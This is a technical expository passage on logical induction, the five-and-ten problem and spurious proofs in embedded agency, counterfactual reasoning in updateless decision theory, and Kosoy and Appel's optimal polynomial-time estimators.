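The proof uses the cautious buyer from the previous section, which never has more than one share open and buys nothing above 8 cents. Suppose p is 10% but the price is below 6 cents on infinitely many days. The proof needs about a tenth of the shares the trader buys to pay out, not just a tenth of shares across all the sentences. The definition guarantees this because the trader's purchases are a test in the class. They are continuous formulas in the prices that an efficient program can write, they lie between 0 and 1, and they add up to infinity, since every sentence is eventually proved or refuted, which frees the trader to buy again. So in the long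 run at least 9% of its shares pay out, and it paid at most 8 cents for each. In every plausible world, its total gain is eventually at least 1 cent per share bought, minus at most $1 for shares that are still open, so the gain grows without limit.

Known algorithms compute the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so on day n a program can work out the digit and write down whichever is true, "it is a 7" or "it is not a 7". This gives an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so by provability induction the price of the true statement approaches $1. The usual illustration, that a logical inductor assigns 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7", is therefore literally wrong for the traders defined earlier.

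The formal example therefore uses digits much further out, at position Ack(n, n). Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any polynomial or exponential. In its usual version, Ack(3, 3) is 61, while Ack(4, 4) has too many digits to fit in the observable universe. The sentence is still short because it contains only the function's definition and the number n.

The 10% then depends on the assumptions that a tenth of the digits of π at these positions are 7s in the long run, and that no test in the class can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common. Both are plausible, since the computed digits look evenly spread, but nobody has proved either. Mathematicians haven't even proved that 7s make up a tenth of all the digits of π, and such a proof wouldn't settle how common they are at these very sparse positions. If the digits had come from independent random draws, both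 assumptions would hold with probability 1.

The inductor also works without these assumptions. If 12% of these digits were 7s, with no further pattern, the price would approach 12 cents. If there were a shortcut for predicting the digits, traders would use it. When the assumptions hold, each price stays near 10 cents only until the deductive process settles the digit, and then moves to $0 or $1.

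### When frequencies never settle

Some sequences look unpredictable but have no long-run frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one from groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. All the sentences in a group are equivalent to the same claim, that a certain very late digit of π is even. If the 1,000 sentences in the fourth group are true, at least 90% of all the sentences up to that point are true. If the 10,000 in the fifth group are then false, the share of true sentences drops to 10% or less. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%, but the sequence isn't pseudorandom by the definition above, because the frequency doesn't converge.

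The remedy is to use only patient tests. A test is patient if there is a limit on the total weight it places between any day n and some later day f(n). If f(n) is late enough, a patient test can't put most of its weight on one group, so its weighted frequency can approach 50% even though the plain frequency swings. A second version of the theorem assumes only that the sequence passes the patient tests, and gives the expected price of 50 cents. Patient tests are enough because a trader can spread out its purchases in the same way. This version also lets the frequency change over time. If prg returns 1 on 30% of even inputs and 60% of odd ones, and is otherwise unpredictable, the price alternates between about 30 and 60 cents.

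The groups also show why it can be hard to judge a predictor by its record. At the end of the fourth group, a reasoner who said 50% every time may have been off by 40 percentage points without having made a mistake. The corresponding theorem on calibration is therefore limited. For example, if the proportion of true sentences converges over the days when the price of that day's sentence is close to 80 cents, it converges to about 80%. If it doesn't converge, it still comes back close to 80% infinitely often.

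### Conditional prices

A deductive process never settles some sentences, because the theory neither proves nor refutes them. By the *non-dogmatism* theorem, the limiting price of such a sentence lies strictly between $0 and $1. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying at ever lower prices, like the one in the previous section, or by selling at ever higher ones. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that if the theory doesn't refute a sentence φ, then the limiting price P∞(φ) is at least C × 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on φ.

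A theorem on *uniform non-dogmatism* extends the result to theories with infinitely many axioms. For any consistent list of axioms that a program can generate, the limiting price of "the first n axioms are all true" stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. If an inductor instead treated the axioms of set theory as independent coin tosses, the probability that they all hold would be about 0.1% for the first ten and 0 for the whole list.

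This is useful for conditional probabilities because conditioning on extreme beliefs causes trouble, as Garrabrant and colleagues note in their 2017 summary. On any day, the conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be absurd. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, for example, the ratio is 12. When the price of ψ is 0, the definition sets the conditional price to 1.

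Although this definition is crude, the conditional prices satisfy the logical induction criterion for the theory with ψ added as an axiom, so all the theorems above apply to them. Starting with an inductor for pure logic and conditioning on one more axiom of Peano arithmetic each day also produces an inductor for arithmetic.

Roughly, this works because a trader can build a conditional bet from ordinary shares. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents, so the conditional price of φ given ψ is 40 cents. The trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and pays for it by selling 0.4 of a share of ψ. If ψ is false, the shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. If ψ is true, the trader owes 40 cents and holds a share that pays $1 exactly when φ is true, just as if it had bought φ for 40 cents. Any trader that could exploit the conditional prices can therefore exploit the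 original ones.

The argument needs ψ to be consistent with the theory. If it is, then on every day some plausible world makes ψ true, and traders who correct the conditional prices can make money in that world. If the theory refutes ψ, the deductive process eventually rules out every world in which ψ holds. From then on, all the conditional bets are called off, and nobody can profit from correcting a bad conditional price. The theorem then holds trivially, because adding ψ gives an inconsistent theory with no plausible worlds, and any prices satisfy the criterion for such a theory.

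If a deterministic agent never takes some action, the statement that it takes that action is a refutable condition of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues are somewhat hopeful about the conditional prices before the refutation, when the prices still have to allow for ψ being true. If the refutation takes a long time, those conditional prices are probably reasonable, but Garrabrant and colleagues have not proved this.

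### Trust in later prices

Peano arithmetic can describe computations, including the one that produces an inductor's prices. The inductor therefore also assigns prices to sentences about its own prices, such as "on day 1,000, φ will cost more than 70 cents".

We can get an expected value from such prices by buying a hundredth of a share in each of the sentences "the later price of φ is above 0 cents", "it is above 1 cent", and so on up to 99 cents. This bundle pays the later price of φ, to within a cent, so its cost today is the inductor's expectation of that price. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, the gap between today's price and the expected later price shrinks to zero. If φ cost 40 cents and the bundle 55, a trader could sell the bundle and buy φ. It could later sell φ at its new price to cover what it owed on the bundle, and keep about 15 cents.

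*Self-trust* is a stronger property. Very roughly, today's price for φ, conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, is at least 95 cents, even if its unconditional price is low. Suppose this fails. For example, "the later price is above 95 cents" costs 10 cents today, and "φ is true and the later price is above 95 cents" costs only 5, which makes the conditional price 50 cents. A trader can then profit either way by buying one share of the combined claim for 5 cents and selling 0.95 of a share of the condition for 9.5 cents. If the later price is not above 95 cents, both are worthless and the trader keeps 4.5 cents. If it is above 95 cents, the trader sells a share of φ at that price. The proceeds cover the 95 cents it owes on the condition, and its share of the combined claim, which now pays out exactly when φ is true, covers the share of φ it has sold.

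That trader sells φ at 95.1 cents but not at 94.9, and the definition of a trader forbids such jumps. The theorem uses a gradual threshold instead, because the version with a sharp threshold is false. For example, let φ be the sentence "the later price of φ will not be above 95 cents". Given that the later price is above 95 cents, φ is false, so an inductor shouldn't defer to that price.

### A sentence about its own price

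We can replace the 50-cent threshold in the previous section's sentence χ with any threshold p, such as 80 cents. For each day n, let χₙ be true exactly when its own price that day is below p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n approaches p as n grows, for any rational p strictly between 0 and 1.

Two traders enforce this. If the price is below 78 cents on infinitely many days, χₙ is true on those days, and a trader who buys it gains at least 22 cents a share. If the price is above 82 cents on infinitely many days, χₙ is false on those days, and a trader who sells it keeps at least 82 cents a share. Both traders can limit their risk, because a finite computation produces each day's price and the deductive process will eventually prove or disprove χₙ. So after some day the price stays between 78 and 82 cents, and the same argument works for any narrower band.

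Within the band, χₙ is true if its price is even slightly below 80 cents and false otherwise. Traders can't place very different orders on the two sides of this threshold, because their orders are continuous and barely change between 79.9999 and 80.0001 cents. But they could profit if the price usually fell on the same side. The proportion of true sentences therefore keeps returning to about 80%, and to an efficient observer the price looks 80% likely to be just under the threshold. Once day n is over, anyone with the time to compute the exact price knows whether χₙ is true, and the price of χₙ moves to $0 or $1.

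The same thing happens with a program whose output depends on the prediction. For example, a program could look up the inductor's price on day n for "this program returns 1 on input n", then return 1 if the price is below 80 cents and 0 otherwise. A predictor that has to commit first can't be both certain and right, because the program returns 0 if the prediction is 100% and 1 if it is 0%. A logical inductor settles close to 80%, which is never exactly right about a single output but has no bias that an efficient trader could exploit. The circularity leaves the predictor with uncertainty that further analysis of the program's code would not remove, but it doesn't make prediction incoherent.

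MarketMaker finds prices using fixed points, which also appear in more recent work on predictors that are part of the world they predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a predictor that consults an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers its queries. The oracle's answers must reflect what the predictor would compute when using that oracle. The proof that such a pair exists relies on a fixed point among pairs of oracles and predictors. This theory of learning among several agents is not an extension of logical induction, but it deals with the same circularity.

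### How much the guarantees are worth

These results all concern the long run. "The price approaches 10 cents" means that for any margin of error there is a day after which the price stays within it, but the results put no limit on how late that day is. As the previous section explained, no computable formula can give such a limit for theorems in general. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to compute its prices and how quickly those prices converge, but they leave it to others to work out.

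The guarantees also apply only to sequences, so an agent that faces a single decision on one day has no guarantee. An agent that faces an endless series of similar decisions, and can list them efficiently, will eventually have good probabilities for the questions they raise.

Logical inductors also fail Gaifman's condition on general laws, which Hutter and colleagues adopted. It requires the probability of "every number has this property" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no formula of arithmetic can define probabilities that satisfy this condition and give probability 1 to every truth about the ordinary whole numbers, so no program can compute them either. If a formula did define them, another formula could pick out the sentences with probability 1. Among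 the sentences of arithmetic, those are exactly the true ones, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick them out.

Mercier and colleagues then replace truth with provability. The resulting probabilities are definable but still not computable. Logical inductors have a similar limitation. Their daily prices can be computed but become coherent only in the limit, which is not computable.

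Suppose a program never halts but the theory can't prove this. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "the program halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 as n increases. The inductor therefore stops expecting the program to halt within any period that one could specify in advance, although it never becomes certain that the program will run forever.

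Garrabrant and colleagues suggest one way around the algorithm's inability to set priorities. A separate algorithm could decide how to spend the computing time and use a partly trained inductor to estimate which other mathematical facts are likely to be relevant. It might sometimes decide that training the inductor further is the best use of that time. They describe these ideas as "purely speculative".

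## Why is it hard to say what would follow if a program had returned something else?

A logical inductor can predict what a program will return. But an agent that is itself a program also has to compare the results of returning different things, though it will return only one. This is hard even when the agent cares only about money and the choice is between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this *five-and-ten problem* to show that an agent can take the five-dollar bill without making a logical error.

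### How a valid proof leads the agent to take the 5

The agent is a program, and so is the universe it lives in, which pays $5 if the agent returns 5 and $10 if it returns 10. The agent has the code of both programs. It spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

"if the agent takes 5, it receives x, and if the agent takes 10, it receives y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

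Here "if φ then ψ" has its usual meaning in logic, so it is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. If the agent doesn't take the 10, then "if the agent takes 10, it receives 0" is true, and so is "if the agent takes 10, it receives 10". The search could therefore succeed, even though the universe's code gives the agent more for taking the 10.

The agent's mistake comes from Löb's theorem (1955), which concerns theories such as Peano arithmetic that can describe their own proofs. If such a theory can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it can prove φ. An article in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so every such "if provable, then true" claim is true. Yet the theory can prove the claim only when it can prove φ. For example, Peano arithmetic can prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable, then it is true" only if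 it can prove Goldbach's conjecture.

The theorem can be derived from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true". If we add not-φ to its axioms, the enlarged theory can prove that Peano arithmetic does not prove φ. That amounts to proving that not-φ can be added without contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. So not-φ contradicts Peano arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic therefore proves φ.

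Now let S be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it receives 5, and if the agent takes 10, it receives 0". The agent's theory can reason as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then the agent's search will find a proof of S. Since 5 is larger than 0, the agent will take the 5.
3. The universe will pay $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent will not take the 10, so the second half of S is true because its condition is false.
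5. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the 5. S is true only because the agent takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof* and point out that further thought would not correct the error.

Step 2 requires the agent to find the proof before its time runs out. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't guarantee this, since it places no limit on the length of proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version for systems with limited memory and speed. With that version, the argument works if the agent's time limit is large enough.

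The agent may look biased towards taking the 5, because finding a proof can only make it take the 5. Demski and Garrabrant concede this and consider a fairer agent that looks for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, and takes whichever action comes out better. This agent takes the 10, because the legitimate proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the universe's code is harder to analyse. If we replace that code with a convoluted program that provably does the same thing, the shortest proof is a spurious one.

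Knowing the order of its own proof search can also lead an agent to choose the lower payoff. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that goes through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order, records the first one it can prove, and then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If the first payoffs it tries are $5 for taking the $5 and $0 for taking the $10, it takes the $5. The spurious proof that taking the $10 pays $0 works only because the agent knows this order and can therefore infer that it would find such a proof before any other proof about the $10.

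Anyone who controls which proofs the agent sees can therefore control what it does. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. A malicious supplier can give this agent a spurious proof, which will pass the check because it is valid.

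### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy in which the agent, before comparing payoffs, checks whether its theory proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls this rule "play chicken with the universe" and gives the agent an oracle that determines whether any given sentence is provable.

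Suppose the theory proved that the agent does not take the 10. The agent would then take the 10, and the theory would have proved something false. So if the theory is sound, there is no such proof, and the agent never has to carry out the rule.

This is enough to solve the five-and-ten problem. The universe's code provides a proof that taking the 10 pays $10. If there were also a proof that taking the 10 pays nothing, the two together would prove that the agent doesn't take it. The rule has excluded any proof of that, so $10 is the only payoff the agent can prove for the 10, and the agent takes the 10. Slepnev uses the same argument for a different decision problem.

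Benson-Tilsen shows that an agent can get the same protection by always trying the highest possible payoff first. If the theory proved that the agent won't take some action, the agent would record the highest payoff for that action and then choose an action with that recorded payoff. The chosen action pays the highest amount unless the theory has proved something false. Benson-Tilsen also proves that no other search order guarantees the best action to an agent that knows only the available actions and the possible payoffs.

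The drawback is that the agent has to deliberately limit its knowledge of itself. Benson-Tilsen adds that it isn't clear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule also has no obvious counterpart for probabilities. An agent could immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0, but in one framework this may only make the action's probability infinitesimal rather than 0, which is still too small to be useful.

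### Two attempts at a general method

The five-and-ten problem looks easy from outside because we can replace the agent with a program that always takes the 10 and see the resulting payoff. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could similarly find the right payoffs by looking for proofs about other programs in its place. But it would need a description of the universe with a marked gap where the agent goes. Demski and Garrabrant consider drawing the boundary between the agent and the universe to be most of the difficulty.

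Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* examines two ways to do without such a description. Both are versions of *updateless decision theory* (UDT), in which an agent asks what would follow if its decision algorithm returned a given action everywhere that algorithm runs.

The first attempt uses a causal graph, in which arrows show what depends on what. The usual way to predict an action's effects in such a graph is to cut the arrows leading into the action, set it by hand, and trace what follows. Soares and Fallenstein apply this method to a game between two copies of the same program. Each copy gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Neither copy's action causes the other's, so a copy that thinks the other will cooperate with probability p uses the same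 p whichever action it considers. It expects 2p points from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. But this calculation includes cases where the copies act differently, which is impossible for two runs of the same program.

To fix this, they add a "logical" node for the algorithm itself, with arrows to both copies' actions. Changing the algorithm's output now changes both actions, so cooperating gives 2 points and defecting gives 1. This requires identifying every place where the algorithm occurs, but the other copy might be written in a different programming language or deliberately disguised. An opponent might also match the agent's choice 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs a second node for whatever determines whether the opponent matches.

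Even with a complete list of copies, there is no rule for how a change to one algorithm's output should affect other algorithms. Some algorithms refer to the agent's algorithm directly, so the effect on them is clear. Others only tend to give the same answers, or belong to agents that choose their actions using a rough model of this agent. Soares and Fallenstein know of no definition that covers these cases.

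The second attempt uses proofs instead. It lists the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, goes through the actions in turn. It returns the first action a for which Peano arithmetic proves "if the algorithm returns a, this outcome occurs". Nobody has to locate the agent, because a proof about the universe's program takes every copy into account. The method needs an oracle, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they want a definition of a good decision rather than a practical program. More seriously, the method can recommend an action only if there is a proof of what the action leads to, and there may be no such proof in a universe with random events.

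The method can also fail in very simple cases. Suppose a program can return High, Med or Low, for outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and is written to always return Low. If the method checks Med before High, it selects Med as the program's best action. This happens because Peano arithmetic can prove that the program does not return Med, so it can also prove that if the program returns Med, the outcome is worth 3.

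This doesn't happen when the method evaluates itself, because it tries the best outcome first and so has the protection that Benson-Tilsen described. But the method can't reliably determine what would follow if some other program acted differently.

### When nothing rules the action out

These failures suggest a test based on proof length. If a conditional is spurious, the quickest way to prove it should be to refute its condition. If it has a proof much shorter than any refutation of its condition, it might be genuine. Scott Garrabrant proposed an informal conjecture along these lines. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a universe in which action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise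 takes action 2.

Assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost all mathematicians do, action 1 would intuitively pay 10. But Peano arithmetic has a short proof that action 1 would pay 0. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10. Because that proof can be checked within Peano arithmetic, Peano arithmetic also proves that the agent takes action 1, and so that the agent receives 10. But the agent receives 10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it must then be inconsistent, so action 1 pays 0.

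The agent therefore takes action 2. But Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that the agent avoids action 1, since that would again amount to proving its own consistency. So the short proof of the wrong conditional here doesn't depend on refuting the condition, and there is no refutation to compare the proof with.

Playing chicken doesn't help with this problem. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out worlds in which it proves falsehoods. The chicken rule ensures that for each action, there are some such worlds in which the agent takes it, but the agent takes action 1 only in worlds where Peano arithmetic has "proved" that it doesn't. If the agent applies the rule to action 1 before action 2, Peano arithmetic is also inconsistent in those worlds, so the agent again concludes that action 1 pays 0.

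### Dividing by a very small probability

An agent can instead compare actions using probabilities, estimating the value of taking the 10 by conditioning on "the agent takes 10". If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, taking the 10 has probability 0, so conditioning on it again means dividing by 0. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail when a deterministic algorithm returns something it doesn't return, and how this would affect other logical facts. They think these questions may not have meaningful answers.

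An agent that is slightly uncertain about its action avoids dividing by 0, but its estimate can still be very wrong. Suppose a logical inductor prices "the agent takes 10" at 0.001 dollars and "the agent takes 10 and receives 10" at 0.0001 dollars. The price of receiving 10, conditional on taking 10, is 0.0001 / 0.001 = 0.1. If the only alternative is to receive nothing, the estimated value of taking the 10 is 0.1 × $10 = $1. Taking the 5 has an estimated value of $5, so the agent takes the 5.

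The correct price for "the agent takes 10 and receives 10" is $0.001, the same as the price of "the agent takes 10", since the universe always pays $10 for the 10. The price was wrong by only $0.0009, but dividing by $0.001 turned this into an error of $9 in the estimate. With the same $0.0009 error, the estimate would have been $9.98 if the price of "the agent takes 10" had been $0.50, and $9.10 if it had been $0.01.

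An accurate conditional probability can also mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone who is confident of almost always taking the left path. They would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged their circuits, and then they would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. Taking the right path may well tend to turn out badly, but if they always go left for this reason, their reasoning is faulty, because the correlation gives them no information about the right path itself.

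### Why no trader corrects the estimate

Traders normally correct a logical inductor's mistakes by making money from them. Garrabrant (2017) explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* why this fails for an action the agent never takes.

Garrabrant considers an endless series of five-and-ten problems, one per day. Each day the agent uses a logical inductor's prices for that day to calculate the expected payoff conditional on each action, and takes the 5 only if its expected payoff is higher. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor for which the agent settles on the 5 instead of eventually learning to take the 10, as one would hope.

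The construction starts with a trader that has most of the wealth in the market and spends it on conditional bets. These bets keep the expected payoff of taking the 5 close to its true value and the expected payoff of taking the 10 close to 0, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 are accurate and lose no money. Its bets about the 10 are badly wrong, but they are called off because the agent doesn't take the 10. So the trader has as much money the next day and can do the same again. Other traders can bet against it, but they have too little money to change the prices much.

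A trader who knows better can't profit from the error either. At the prices in the previous example, a conditional bet that the 10 pays $10 would gain 90 cents if the agent took the 10. But the agent takes the 5, so this bet is called off too. Wealth therefore never moves from the traders who are wrong about the 10 to those who are right.

The false estimate thus keeps the agent from getting the only evidence against it. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as the general pattern, in which a bad prediction about an action stops the agent from taking it, so nothing corrects the prediction.

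Garrabrant's result shows only that some logical inductors lead the agent to take the 5. Others may lead it to take the 10, and the logical induction criterion doesn't favour either kind. The very wealthy trader is a worst case. Theorists often use worst cases because it is hard to analyse in detail how prices develop.

The plain five-and-ten problem is also relatively easy because its payoffs can be proved. Once the deductive process has published the theorem that the agent receives 10 if it takes the 10, "takes 10" and "takes 10 and receives 10" have the same value in every plausible world. Traders can then profit from any difference between the two prices, whatever the agent does. If an inductor's prices always fully respected the theorems published so far, the agent would take the 10. The more serious difficulty arises when nobody can prove the payoffs in time and the agent has to learn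 them from experience.

Adding rich traders who bet that each action has a probability of, say, at least 1% would raise the price of "takes 10" and make the division less sensitive to small errors. But the trader that bets wrongly about the 10 would still lose no money, because its bets would be called off. It loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10, which is the idea behind exploration.

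### What to hold fixed

Even if every price is correct, the prices may not be enough to determine what would have happened. Suppose you guess that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. It's natural to think it would still have landed tails if you had guessed tails, because the guess doesn't affect the coin. Here we change the guess and hold the result of the toss fixed.

But we could hold something else fixed, such as the fact that your guess was wrong. If you had guessed tails and still been wrong, the coin would have landed heads. This is a silly answer, but the probabilities don't show why. If the coin is fair and you are equally likely to guess either side, each of the four combinations of guess and result has a probability of 25%, so your guess is independent both of the result and of whether you are wrong.

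We can call a counterfactual *thin* if it holds fixed a quantity that is independent of the action and that, together with the action, determines the outcome. Both answers about the coin are thin counterfactuals. A *thick* counterfactual also requires a reason to hold that quantity fixed rather than another. For the coin, our knowledge of causes provides the reason, since guessing doesn't change how a coin lands.

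For logical facts, it is much less clear what could provide the reason. Suppose two programs each return 0 or 1, and an inductor prices all four combinations at 25 cents. The first returns 0 and the second returns 1. If the first had returned 1, what would the second have returned? If we hold the second program's output fixed, the answer is 1. If we instead hold fixed that the sum of the outputs is odd, the answer is 0. The parity of the sum is as much a mathematical fact as the second output, and a third program could compute it. We might prefer to hold the second program's output fixed because its code doesn't mention the first program, but Soares and Fallenstein's graphs show how hard it is to turn that preference into a general rule. A logical inductor doesn't supply one, because its prices only give the probabilities of the combinations.

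Thin counterfactuals give different answers in individual cases but the same answers on average. Whichever quantity we hold fixed, the second program returns 1 in half the cases where the first returns 1, because the conditional probability is one half. An agent that ranks its actions by conditional expected value therefore doesn't have to decide what to hold fixed, but it does need those expectations to be well determined for every action, including the ones it doesn't take.

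## When must two good predictors agree about an outcome that does not occur?

A logical inductor can undervalue the ten-dollar bill forever, because nobody wins or loses a conditional bet about an action the agent never takes. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, developed another approach to logical uncertainty that sometimes rules out this error (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016). It uses *optimal estimators*, efficient algorithms whose average squared error no other efficient algorithm beats by more than a negligible amount. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) proves that under certain conditions, any two optimal estimators give nearly the same predictions about what follows from an event, even when the event doesn't happen.

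### Scoring an estimator over many questions

In an example from Kosoy and Appel, a car passes with the license plate 7614829, and a friend offers you ten-to-one odds that the number isn't prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you can check that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime, and ruling out those three factors raises the probability to over 20%, so you should take the bet. You would lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099. With more time you could have tried 7, 11, 13 and so on. Each prime that didn't divide the number would have raised the probability a little, until 271 reduced it to 0.

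The sensible probability therefore depends on how much computing the reasoner can do. But a single number is a poor test of an estimate, because someone who blindly said 0% would have scored better here than someone who reasoned carefully. Kosoy and Appel instead score an estimator by its average performance over many questions.

An estimation problem has two parts. The first is a function f that gives the correct answer to each question, for example 1 if a certain program returns 1 on input x and 0 if it doesn't. The second is a probability distribution over the inputs for each problem size k. An estimator P is an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in k and returns a number P(x). It is optimal if every efficient rival Q satisfies

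E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over inputs of size k and ε(k) is negligible.

When a predictor can't distinguish the inputs in a group, it minimizes its average squared error by estimating the group's average answer for each one. Suppose the answer is 1 for 30% of the inputs and 0 for the rest, and no efficient algorithm can tell which are which. Estimating 0.3 for all of them gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Estimating 0.5 gives 0.25, and estimating 0 gives 0.30.

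For some problems, the best estimate is the same for every input. Let g be a one-way function that never gives two strings the same value. One-way means that g is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it except with negligible probability. Let x and y be random strings of k bits. An estimator receives g(x) and y and must estimate the probability that x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1. Together, g(x) and y determine whether the number is odd, but a theorem of Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin implies that no efficient algorithm can guess this noticeably better than a coin toss. Kosoy and Appel show that always estimating ½ is therefore optimal. The example assumes that one-way functions exist, which cryptographers rely on but nobody has proved.

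### Negligible errors, random bits and advice

The definition has to allow some slack, because a rival can always store the answers to finitely many questions. An *error space* is a set of functions that count as negligible. Kosoy and Appel call it a "fall space". They require that the sum of two negligible functions is negligible, that anything smaller than a negligible function is negligible, and that the set contains at least one function of the form 2^(−h(k)), where h is a polynomial. In the strictest common version, ε(k) is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/kⁿ for every n, so 2⁻ᵏ is negligible but 1/k⁵ isn't.

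An estimator may also use random bits and *advice*, a short string it is given for each problem size. One can think of advice as the result of slow calculations done beforehand. Advice can do anything the same number of random bits can do. If an estimator tosses 20 coins, at least one of the possible sequences of heads and tails gives an error no larger than the average, and the advice can contain that sequence.

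Allowing more advice makes more estimators available, but an optimal estimator then has to match estimators that use more advice. Ideally, an estimator would use no advice and still match those that do.

### Errors without a usable pattern

An estimator can correct for any pattern in its errors that an efficient algorithm can detect. Suppose P always estimates 0.5, but the answer is 1 for 60% of even inputs and 40% of odd inputs. Then P isn't optimal, because estimating 0.6 on even inputs and 0.4 on odd ones reduces the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.24.

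To state this in general, let a test S be an efficient algorithm that sees the question and the estimate and returns a number between −1 and 1. P has the *orthogonality* property if, for every such test,

E[(P − f) × S] is negligible.

The name comes from geometry, where the shortest line from a point to a plane meets the plane at a right angle. Here f is the point, the efficient algorithms form something like a plane, and P is the nearest algorithm to f.

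Kosoy and Appel show that optimality and orthogonality are nearly equivalent. Suppose P is optimal, and a test S finds a pattern of size δ, so E[(P − f) × S] = δ. We can assume δ is positive, since otherwise we can use −S. Now consider the rival P − tS, which corrects each estimate by a small multiple of the test's result. Its squared error is

E[(P − f)²] − 2tδ + t² E[S²].

Since P is optimal, this can't be lower than P's error by more than ε. E[S²] is at most 1, so 2tδ − t² ≤ ε. Setting t = √ε gives δ ≤ √ε.

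If no rival can reduce the squared error by more than 0.0001, then no test can find a pattern larger than the square root of that, 0.01. Because of the square root, orthogonality may hold only for a larger error space than optimality does. This makes no difference under the strictest standard above, because if a function shrinks faster than every power of 1/k, so does its square root. The argument also needs a very small amount of advice to choose t at each size.

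In the other direction, suppose P has the orthogonality property and Q is any efficient rival. Then

E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + E[(Q − P)²] + 2E[(Q − P)(P − f)].

Q − P is an efficient test, up to a constant factor, so the last term is negligible. The term before it can't be negative, so Q can't be noticeably better than P.

### Why two optimal estimators agree

Suppose two efficient estimators are equally accurate, but one is always 0.2 higher than the other. Their average is also an efficient estimator, and its squared error is lower by a quarter of 0.2², or 0.01. So neither original estimator was optimal.

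Kosoy and Appel prove uniqueness from orthogonality. For two estimators P and Q,

E[(P − Q)²] = E[(P − f)(P − Q)] − E[(Q − f)(P − Q)].

An efficient algorithm can run both estimators and subtract, so P − Q is a test. The first term on the right is negligible because P has the orthogonality property, and the second is negligible because Q has it. The average squared difference between the estimators is therefore negligible. The proof also assumes that very long inputs are rare enough to ignore.

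This result limits only how much the estimators differ on average. If the average squared difference is 0.0001, they can differ by 0.1 or more on at most 1% of inputs, but they may disagree completely on a few rare ones. The result does not constrain them on inputs that have probability 0.

Optimal estimates also behave like probabilities. Adding the estimates for two incompatible events gives an optimal estimate for the event that either happens. With enough advice, the estimates are also well calibrated, and the bound on their calibration error is tighter for ranges they fall in more often. Suppose the relevant error is 0.0001 and P's estimates lie between 70% and 80% on a quarter of all inputs. Kosoy and Appel's bound then puts the true frequency on those inputs between 68% and 82%. If the estimates fall in this range on only 1% of inputs, the bound widens to 60–90%.

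### Which problems have optimal estimators

Optimal estimators exist for every estimation problem, even if f is uncomputable, provided they may use advice and the error space is large enough. Kosoy and Appel prove this by adding a second parameter, a computing budget t. For each size n and budget t, the advice is the program with the lowest average squared error among those up to a certain length that run for at most t steps. The estimator runs this program. Advice of length proportional to the logarithm of the parameters is enough.

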